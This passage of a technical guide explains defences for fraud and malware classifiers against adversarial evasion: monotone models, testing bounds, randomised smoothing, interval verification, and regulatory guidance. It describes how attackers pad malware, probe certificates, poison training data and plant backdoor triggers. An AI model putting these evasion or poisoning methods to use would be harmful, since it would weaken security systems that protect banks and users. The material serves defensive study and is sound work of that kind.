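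They used XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, which can enforce monotone constraints. Whenever a tree splits on a constrained feature, the side with higher values must not get a lower score. The program also passes upper and lower bounds down to both branches, so later splits can't undo the order. A boosted model adds up the scores of its trees, so if no tree's score can fall when a feature rises, the total can't fall either.

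On the bank's small tree, the constraint would rule out a leaf of −0.2 above a leaf of 0.6. The bank would have to either flag the honest house purchases too or stop flagging the middle group. A monotone model loses real patterns in the data as well as accidental ones, which makes it less accurate.

On average over five test dates, the monotone malware detector caught 61.9% of malware, with a false alarm rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the original features caught 74.6%, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points in detection the "cost of security". Since the two detectors also used different features, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the monotonicity constraint.

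Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either detector flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector accounted for 56%, which an attacker could not hide with any of the changes they considered easy, though the attacker could still hide the other 17%.

Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018 and runs them alongside ordinary ones. They detect less malware overall, but one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models miss. The monotone models don't treat a digital signature as evidence that a file is safe, because criminals have obtained valid certificates by impersonating real companies. Incer and colleagues had assumed that attackers could not get a trusted signature, though they counted only signatures from well-known signers as trusted.

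Detectors that watch a program while it runs can use the same idea. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, new lines in the program's activity log can only raise the probability that it is malicious, so harmless-looking activity can't lower that probability.

### Features that padding can lower

A monotone model prevents evasion by padding only if padding can't lower the model's input features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that if no permitted change to a program lowers any feature, and the model's score never falls when features rise, then no permitted change can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

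Proportions break the first condition. Suppose 40 of the 100 text strings in a malicious file are suspicious. If the attacker adds 300 harmless strings, the suspicious share drops from 40% to 10%, and a monotone model that uses this share will lower its score. The bank's input a could have the same weakness. If it compares a payment with the account's recent average, a fraudster who controls the account can make some medium-sized payments to make a later large one look less unusual.

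Gimenez and colleagues tested several Windows malware detectors on a standard set of features, which includes proportions, and on 40 features they chose because attackers can't easily lower them. In the table, "ranking" measures how well the model ranks malware above harmless files, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. "Resisted" is the share of 200 detected malware samples that all eight attacks failed to disguise.

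| Model | Standard features: ranking | Standard features: resisted | Chosen features: ranking | Chosen features: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |

With the standard features, the monotone models were worse than the ordinary models at both resisting attacks and ranking files. With the chosen features, the ordinary models resisted attacks nearly as well as the monotone models and ranked files much better. But the evidence for the ordinary models' resistance comes from eight attacks, each limited to one minute, while the monotone models have a proof that covers every combination of the permitted changes.

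Better features can also deal with substitutions. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the first function's count falls and the second's rises. Adding the two counts gives a feature that the swap doesn't affect. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to find such combinations from examples of attacks. The network resisted in 96.0% of cases on the standard features and had a ranking score of 93.0%, but it protects only against the kinds of changes in its examples.

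### How much detection the constraint costs

Herzog and colleagues compared ordinary and monotone versions of four kinds of Android malware detector. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and measured performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The table shows F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

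| Kind of detector | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

A white-box padding attack got at least 96% of detected malware past the ordinary version of each detector, and none past the monotone versions.

MalSets, their own design, gives up less because it constrains only the last step. It turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. If two features give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the app's summary is (0.9, 0.3). Adding a harmless feature with the values (0.1, 0.2) changes nothing, and no addition can lower either number. The model then computes the score with weights that can't be negative. The standard network adds features together, so harmless ones can cancel out suspicious ones. Making only its output weights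 non-negative therefore didn't stop the white-box attack, which still succeeded every time.

The main alternative was retraining on attacked apps, which is similar to adversarial training. When monthly updates included padded malware, the share of detected malware that evaded the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and the ordinary version's F1 under attack was 36.7. That F1 dropped to 30.3 when the attacker kept padding until an app was also unlikely to be selected for labelling. The monotone version scored 38.4 in both cases. It is the better choice if padding attacks are common, but without attacks its F1 is almost 10 points lower than the ordinary version's.

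The loss in performance varies greatly between tasks. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that monotone boosted trees caught 86.7% of spam accounts on Twitter, compared with 87.0% for ordinary trees, and raised slightly more false alarms. In Kumar's earthquake data, constraints on three of the four features cut accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. A bank can't assume either result for its own model, but it can use its data to train models with and without the constraints and compare them.

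### Verifying a model that is already trained

A bank that can't choose how a supplier trains a model it buys may still be able to prove that the model is monotone, if it can inspect the model's structure. Boosted trees divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score, so a solver can search them all for two inputs that differ only in one feature and whose scores are in the wrong order. The solver returns either such a pair or a proof that none exists.

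Verifying a constrained model with 100 trees in this way took Kumar 480 seconds. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total and proved the same thing, because a sum of monotone trees is monotone. The shortcut can't prove that a model breaks the rule, since rises in other trees may outweigh a fall in one.

Chen and colleagues use the failures to repair the model. Their program finds a pair that breaks the rule, retrains the model while requiring the correct order for that pair, and repeats until the solver finds no more violations. Median training time on their datasets ranged from 25 minutes to three days, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees.

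They also trained neural networks to be monotone with a form of adversarial training that used PGD to search for violations and penalised the ones it found. Further PGD searches found violations in the finished networks on all three datasets. Adversarial training can make violations rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that a network follows a rule on every input.

Proving that a neural network is monotone is much harder than proving it for a linear model. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that proving monotonicity has the same computational complexity as certifying robustness, so the same solvers can do both. Such proofs also matter outside security, because regulators in credit scoring and insurance pricing require that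 a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises.

A proof that covers fewer inputs may be enough. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire-detection network, fixes one background and one target in each check and varies only the target's intensity. The solver then varies a single number instead of a whole image, but the result covers only that background and target.

### Where the direction is unclear or the attacker can remove things

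Many features, such as the bank's device code and the hour of a payment, have no agreed direction. Other features change direction with the circumstances. Several new payees on a personal account may be a bad sign, but a company that has just moved its payroll to the bank will add dozens in a day. A directional test can leave out company accounts, but a monotone constraint applies to every input, so the bank would need a separate model for companies or would have to leave the feature unconstrained.

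The attacker's costs can help to choose a direction, so that a spammer has to pay to look less suspicious. Chen and colleagues required the spam score not to rise as an account gained followers, because followers cost money. They also required it not to fall as the user name got longer, because short names cost more. On an underground forum, accounts with names of at most four characters sold for an average of $1,598, and those with longer names for $298.

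A monotone constraint also doesn't determine how high a score is. Kumar's constrained model still predicted sideways movement at some sites with weak shaking, far from any riverbank or similar edge, even though the rules excluded it there. Similarly, a monotone fraud model could score a huge payment from a new account higher than a small one and still flag neither.

The bank's original formula has the right direction for a, b and c, but the fraudster can still get the sample payment through by stealing less, so the rule makes evasion more expensive but does not prevent it.

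Malware authors can likewise try to remove or disguise suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues leave this as an open problem and note that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning either. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotone models withstood insertions better than models trained against both insertions and deletions, but did worse when the attacker could do both.

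## What a passed test guarantees, and what needs a proof

A bank that can't prove its fraud model follows a rule can still test whether it does. Suppose the bank draws 3,000 payments at random, makes each one more unusual in size, and finds that the fraud score never falls. The model may still break the rule on other payments, but the bank can calculate an upper limit on how often it does.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

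(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 passes the bound is 0.1%, because at any higher failure rate all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. A hundred passes rule out only rates above 3%, which is why the small decision tree, whose fault affected 0.5% of payments, usually passed a test of that size. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%.

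A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable if the failures are accidents. An attacker, however, can keep trying and needs only one success. At that rate, 1,000 random attempts find at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

and 3,000 attempts find one with probability 95%. An attacker who searches instead of guessing needs far fewer.

### Cases from one template

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Test suites for text models rarely meet this condition, because a model that handles one sentence from a template usually handles the others.

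HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) tests hate speech detectors on 3,728 cases covering 29 behaviours, such as recognising that "No [group] deserves to die" is not hateful. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) points out that cases for the same behaviour share similar patterns, and some come from the same template. If a detector passed all 3,728 cases and they were independent, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.08%. If the cases for each behaviour always passed or failed together, there would be only 29 independent results, and the bound would be about 10%.

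Even 10% would be too generous, because the 29 behaviours are not a random sample. Röttger and colleagues chose them after interviewing 21 people who work on online hate. No formula gives the failure rate on behaviours that nobody thought to include.

The same problem affects invariance tests. Ten altered copies of each of 300 payments make 3,000 pairs, but the bank has still sampled only 300 payments.

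### Sampling against search

Suppose a, b and c can each move by up to 0.25 in the sample payment, which scores 0.8, ignoring limits on their valid values. The worst change lowers the score by 0.875, which is enough to get the payment through, and the only other changes that work are close to it. About 1 in 1,800 changes picked uniformly at random works, so a test of 1,000 random changes has a 57% chance of finding none. FGSM finds one in a single step, and its advantage over random testing grows with the number of inputs.

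A random sample with no failures therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. A search that finds a failure gives the bank an example to study, but a search that finds none gives no upper bound, because a better attack may still succeed.

### Probabilistic robustness

Some researchers ask only that a model withstand most changes within a budget, and not all of them. The probabilistic robustness of a model f on an input x with label y is

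PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ is a random change. A tester can estimate it by sampling. It is a sensible measure when the changes come from something like camera noise, which isn't trying to fool anyone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared ways of training for this goal with adversarial training, using 229 models, 10 network designs and seven image datasets. The table shows their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The "random changes" columns give the average share of random changes that the model withstood, counting only images it initially classified correctly. A size of 0.03 is close to the usual budget of 8/255.

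| Training | Clean accuracy | Random changes, size 0.03 | Random changes, size 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Worst of several random changes (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0.0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 48.99% | 25 |
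| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% | 160 |

AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors.

The noise-trained network withstood 99.12% of random changes, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. For 94.9% of the images it classified correctly, at least 99% of random changes caused no error. Someone who tried 30 random changes on such an image would usually have found no errors.

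Adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness, while noise training improved only one. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed only at random changes. They also found that the code for an earlier study seemed to count models as robust on images they got wrong every time. They left those images out because consistent errors are not evidence of robustness.

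Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, still see room for such a method. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that simplifies to

PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under random changes) / L*

where L* is the smallest loss on any misclassified input. With the usual loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the model gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. If the average loss is 0.07, then at most about 10% of random changes can fool the model.

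Their method finds attacked images with a noisy gradient search and gives the most extreme ones slightly less weight in training. A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way withstood 80.62% of the largest random changes tested, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. But its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training, so the method is a worse choice than PGD training for a model that faces attackers.

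The case for the method is also weaker when it is compared with other forms of adversarial training. On a larger CIFAR-100 network, it withstood 67.12% of the largest random changes and had 17.26% accuracy under PGD. An older method, MART, scored 66.51% and 24.67% on the same measures, although its clean accuracy was about 7 points lower. The weighting's contribution is also unclear. At the paper's example setting, an image with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of an image with no loss. Removing the weights lowered the score by about 3 points on the larger CIFAR-100 network and made no difference on a smaller one.

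### Training on failed tests

When a test fails, an obvious repair is to add cases like it to the training data. Invariance and directional tests often have no labels, so the trainer penalises the broken rule instead. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, use a loss that pushes the model to give the same prediction for an original and its altered copy. For directional tests, they measure how far the output moved the wrong way, e, and use the loss

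−log(1 − e)

If a probability should not rise but goes from 0.6 to 0.8, e is 0.2 and the loss is about 0.22. The loss is zero if the probability falls.

A repair like this can teach the model the general behaviour or only the test cases. To find out which, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained hate speech detectors on tweets and then on half of the HateCheck cases, leaving out one behaviour at a time. Accuracy on the missing behaviour improved. The improvement was even larger when they left out all cases about one targeted group, such as Muslims or disabled people, probably because the same templates covered the other groups. But when they left out a whole class of behaviours, such as those involving negation, training on the other classes didn't help. The detectors also became worse at classifying ordinary tweets.

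In a 2023 study, they repeated the experiment with the CheckList suites for three tasks. They trained the models first on ordinary data, then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases. Each score below is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on tests and the accuracy on ordinary data, so it is low if either one is low.

| Task | No tests in training | Behaviour seen in training | New behaviour | New class of behaviour | New type of test |
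|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Matching questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

All three models improved by about 20 points on new cases of behaviours they had trained on. But the reading model improved by less than a point on new behaviours and got worse on new classes. Someone who saw only the first result would think the repair had worked equally well on all three tasks.

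Some repairs transferred badly because two tests looked alike but had opposite answers. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained on only one of these templates tends to give that template's answer to both.

Training on tests alone did far more damage. The share of ordinary questions that the reading model answered exactly right fell from 84.58% to 3.82%, compared with 83.41% when ordinary data was mixed in. Some of the reading models had learned to answer with the first word, a full stop or nothing, which passes an invariance test. A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests classified 95.18% of ordinary film-review sentences as negative, when fewer than half were.

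Once a model has been trained on a test, passing that test is no longer independent evidence. The rule of three assumes that the model had no chance to adapt to the test cases, but training adapts it to exactly those cases. New cases from the same template help only a little, because the model may have learned the template. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods. A bank that trains on them anyway should keep whole classes of tests out of training and use those to judge the repair.

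Choosing between models can cause the same problem even if none of them was trained on the tests. A model with a 0.3% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. If the bank builds 20 versions with this failure rate, and their results are independent of one another, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes every test. The bank might then deploy that version and report that it passed every test, although it is no better than the others.

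### When a proof is easy

Testing is a proof if the tester can try every possibility. The device code in the fraud score has only three values, so testing a flagged payment with each of the other two shows whether changing the code alone can remove the flag. The other inputs vary continuously, so a proof has to cover infinitely many values at once.

For a linear score this takes one division. The sample payment scores 0.8, and the weights on a, b and c are 2, −1 and 0.5. If d stays fixed, the smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero is

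0.8 / √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) = 0.35

No attack can get the payment through with a smaller change. For an ℓ∞ change, the limit is 0.8 / 3.5, or about 0.23, as in the earlier example. Neural networks don't have such a simple formula, so researchers either change how the network makes its decision or calculate a cautious bound on its output.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable margin of safety. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an input, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and run the original classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If the original classifier gives the most common class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then the smoothed classifier's answer can't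 change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r. All the noisy copies shift with it, by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the attacker heads straight for a flat boundary with all the wrong answers on the other side. The share of copies that get the original answer then falls to

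Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

At r = 0.3, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. The original answer keeps its majority until r reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

Random sampling supports a proof for the smoothed classifier because that classifier decides by majority over noisy copies of the input. To fool it, an attacker has to change the answer on a large share of those copies, and a small change to the input can't do that. Sampling is weak evidence that an ordinary classifier will resist attack, because the attacker needs to find only one bad point.

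The proof depends on an estimate of pA, so it has a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large, and used 100,000 noisy copies per image. If all n copies get the same answer, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a lower bound on pA of α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. This bound limits the radius they could certify. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 0.75 and 100,000 certify about 1.9, so a thousand times as much computation gives only about two and a half times the radius.

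Their results on ImageNet were:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly, with a proof that no change within the given radius alters the prediction. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, so accuracy on unaltered images falls.

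These radii are small. If every colour value in an ImageNet photograph changes by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, the ℓ2 distance is about 6, twelve times the radius in the first row. The proof therefore covers changes spread over the whole image only if they are much smaller than those tested on the leaderboards.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Classifying one with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the vote was too close to decide on 12% of images, and the classifier gave no answer for those. An attacker can deliberately cause close votes, so a system that uses smoothing needs a safe way to handle inputs with no answer.

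### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant, K, which is the most that a model's score can change per unit of distance the input moves. If the score is s and the decision boundary is at zero, no change to the input smaller than |s|/K can alter the answer. The proof for the bank's linear formula was of this kind, with K = 2.29.

Smoothing fits the same pattern. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 review, explains that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any original model, which can therefore be a black box. In the worked example, 1/σ is 2, so Φ⁻¹(pA) needs a distance of at least 0.64 to fall from 1.28 to zero.

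For an ordinary deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but K is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build networks whose layers can't increase distances. Until recently these were mostly small, with at most 32 million weights, and did badly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion weights and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Their certificates have no sampling error and don't need thousands of noisy copies.

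According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks now give the best certified results against ℓ2 changes. For ℓ1 changes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier smoothing method in its comparison. At a radius of 3, the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. The method replaces much of the sampling with a formula and is nearly ten times faster. However, the formula treats the network as linear near each input, so the certificates are only as reliable as that approximation. The approximation deserves checking because the improvement is so large.

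### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Formal verification works on the network itself, without adding noise. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each unit could take.

Suppose a small fraud network uses only a and b. It has two hidden units, each of which replaces negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b)

s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

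For a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0.5 and the score is 0.3, so the bank flags the payment. Let a and b each move by up to ε. Each hidden unit then has an interval centred on its original value, which extends on each side by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. This is 3ε for h₁ and 2ε for h₂. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the same rule for a whole layer, using a matrix of weights. The method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ to get the lowest possible score.

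| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of h₁ | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| Range of h₂ | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Lower bound on the score | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| True lowest score | 0.15 | 0.06 |

At ε = 0.05 the bound is above zero, which proves that the payment keeps its flag. At ε = 0.08 the payment still keeps its flag, but the method can't prove it. The lowest h₁ requires a small a and the highest h₂ requires a large a, so the two can't occur together, but the method computes the bound as if they could. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

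An exact method can avoid them by splitting the problem into cases according to which hidden units are zero. In this example neither unit can reach zero, so there is only one case and the score is a − 2b + 0.1. But a network with 50 units that may or may not be zero could have 2⁵⁰ cases. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that exact verification is NP-hard, and that modern programs use cautious bounds to rule out many cases at once.

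How a network is trained also affects how easy it is to verify. PGD training minimises the loss on the worst change it can find, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss, whereas training on interval bounds minimises an upper bound on that loss. PGD-trained networks are hard to verify, while those trained only on interval bounds are easier to verify but less accurate. The best recent methods combine the two kinds of training. Melis and colleagues first train a robust "teacher" network with PGD, then train a second network to match the teacher's answers on attacked images while keeping its own interval bounds tight. Certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher than when the second network copied the teacher's internal features.

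Surprisingly, tighter bounds tend to make training worse. According to earlier work cited by Melis and colleagues, this is because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

Interval bounds usually need only one pass per certificate, but they use a lot of memory and work only for certain network designs. Smoothing works with nearly any model but needs many passes, which can run in parallel. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that researchers rarely compare the methods on these requirements, so a company has little evidence for choosing between them.

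### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. Suppose a fraudster has already altered a payment so that the bank's formula gives it −0.2. This payment also has a certificate, which guarantees that, with d fixed, no ℓ2 change smaller than about 0.09 will make the bank flag it. Cullen and colleagues stress that adversarial examples can have valid certificates, so a certificate doesn't show that an input is clean. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but a bank doesn't know the correct answer when a payment arrives.

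The guarantee also holds only for the stated distance. An ℓ2 certificate rarely covers a rotated image, and the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees is much smaller than its ℓ2 radius. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees that the prediction stays the same if every value changes by at most 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. The fraud score is less suited to such a guarantee, because adding Gaussian noise to a device code produces codes for devices that don't exist.

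Certificates can even help an attacker. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows not to search within it for an adversarial example and can take a longer first step. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

They acknowledge the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, but worry that the word "certified" will lead companies to neglect other defences. This is a good objection to careless advertising but a weaker one to the proofs, which rule out every attack within the stated radius, including attacks nobody has invented.

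Certified accuracy is still an estimate from a sample. Cohen and colleagues ran their certification on 500 ImageNet images, so their 49% figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, even for new photographs of the same kind.

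## Using the three defences in a security programme

A company with a fraud or malware model has to decide which of the three defences to use, and what to do about attacks that none of them stops. Most official guidance recommends attacking a model before release, and some mentions adversarial training, but very little mentions invariance or directional expectation tests.

### What the guidance recommends

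NIST's taxonomy follows the research most closely. In it, Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have held up against strong evasion attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. They don't say how robust a model should be, because acceptable risk depends on how the model is used.

The European standards body ETSI gives more practical guidance in its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which uses examples, including a company's fraud detector, to show how to meet a list of security provisions. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to build systems that withstand adversarial attacks. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires a security assessment before release, which for the fraud detector includes evasion attacks. Adversarial training appears under provision 5.1.3-4, where the company switches to a new version of a supplier's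 model that "includes additional adversarial training to withstand evasions" and then fine-tunes it on its own data. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to attacks, so the company should repeat the supplier's robustness tests afterwards.

ETSI has since issued a European Standard on the same subject, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For testing methods, the guide refers readers to an annex of Singapore's Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems, among other sources.

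ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) is the only document here that names this family of tests. It lists metamorphic testing as a technique and notes that suitable relations can be hard to find when the link between inputs and outputs isn't obvious. It allows relations more complex than equality, so directional tests could qualify, although it doesn't name them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security controls for AI. Control MDS-06 covers white-box and black-box attack tests, with a security review at least every six months. Control MDS-07 covers hardening the model. Its main recommendations include writing suitable system prompts, which a fraud scorer doesn't have. It lists adding adversarial examples to the training data only as an additional technique that a company "may" use. The Alliance also points out that hardening requires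 access to the model's weights. A bank that can only query a supplier's model can therefore test it but can't harden it.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity rules of the EU AI Act. AESIA (2025) describes a development team that builds the model and a second that attacks it, with automated attacks after every change to the model.

| Guidance | Adversarial training | Attacks as tests | Invariance or directional tests |
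|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | One of three main defences against evasion | Adaptive attacks | Not among the defences against evasion |
| ETSI, guide | An example under 5.1.3-4 | Before release (5.2.5-1) and after major retraining (5.4.1-2) | Not in the testing provisions |
| ETSI, security testing | Outside its subject | About 20 attack methods | Metamorphic testing |
| AESIA | One technique among many | After every model change | Not in its controls against adversarial attacks |
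| Cloud Security Alliance | Optional, under MDS-07 | MDS-06 | Not in MDS-06 or MDS-07 |

Some of AESIA's advice does not match the research. It recommends defensive distillation, randomising inputs and feature squeezing against evasion, but these belong to families of defences that mostly failed once researchers designed attacks for them. It also calls separate networks that detect adversarial examples effective, but Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and that later work found detection as hard as building a robust classifier. AESIA's version of adversarial training adds known adversarial examples to the training set, which is weaker than generating new ones against the current model. A company could follow all of this advice and still have a model that is easy to fool, so it needs to test the measures with adaptive attacks.

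### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph requires, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The paragraph does not prescribe a method, so adversarial training is one of several ways to comply.

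The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore normally apply to a bank's credit model but not its fraud model.

Under the original Act, Article 15 would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. AESIA plans to update its guide once the package passes. A company should check the date in the Act's current text, since older summaries may give the original one.

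European standards bodies are also drafting a technical standard for these duties, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, whose scope repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word. The standard matters because the Act gives developers little to measure their systems against. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

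### Which control addresses which threat

The three defences help with very few of the threats that the law and the guidance list together. In the table, "prevents" means the control makes the attack fail, and "reveals" means it can expose the weakness to the defender.

| Threat | Adversarial training | Invariance tests | Directional tests | What must do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Prevents some attacks, mainly those similar to the training attacks | Reveals reliance on things that should not matter | Reveals scores that move the wrong way | Choice of features, rate limits, monitoring |
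| Poisoning | Prevents some damage if the labels are right | Reveals damage that a test happens to cover | Reveals damage that a test happens to cover | Control over who can add or change training data |
| Backdoors | Does not address, and may make worse | Reveals only if a test includes the trigger | Reveals only if a test includes the trigger | Checks on data and on suppliers' models |
| Model extraction | Does not address, and may make easier | Does not address | Does not address | Access control, rate limits, less detailed outputs |
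| Membership inference | Does not address, and usually makes worse | Does not address | Does not address | Privacy methods in training, less detailed outputs |

Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the attacker picks the trigger. Suppose someone with access to the bank's training data labels every fraudulent payment of exactly €417.23 as honest. A directional test that raises payments by random amounts will almost never produce that figure.

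AESIA recommends a method called STRIP, which works like an invariance test in reverse, because too much stability is a warning sign. The tester changes an input heavily and checks how much the output varies. A normal input usually gets different answers as its content changes, but an input that contains a trigger tends to keep getting the attacker's chosen answer.

Malware detectors are especially vulnerable to poisoning because their makers collect new samples from outside sources. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. The attackers can't choose the labels, but they can still choose files that the model learns from. A drop in ordinary measures such as accuracy usually reveals poisoning meant to ruin the whole model, but usually not a backdoor.

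### What real attackers do

Evidence suggests that most real attackers use simple methods. The 100 adversarial examples that Apruzzese and colleagues found among a phishing detector's uncertain pages, described earlier, relied on cropping, masking or blurring. The detector used several models to examine different parts of each page and passed uncertain cases to human analysts, so those 100 pages confused the models but did not necessarily escape detection.

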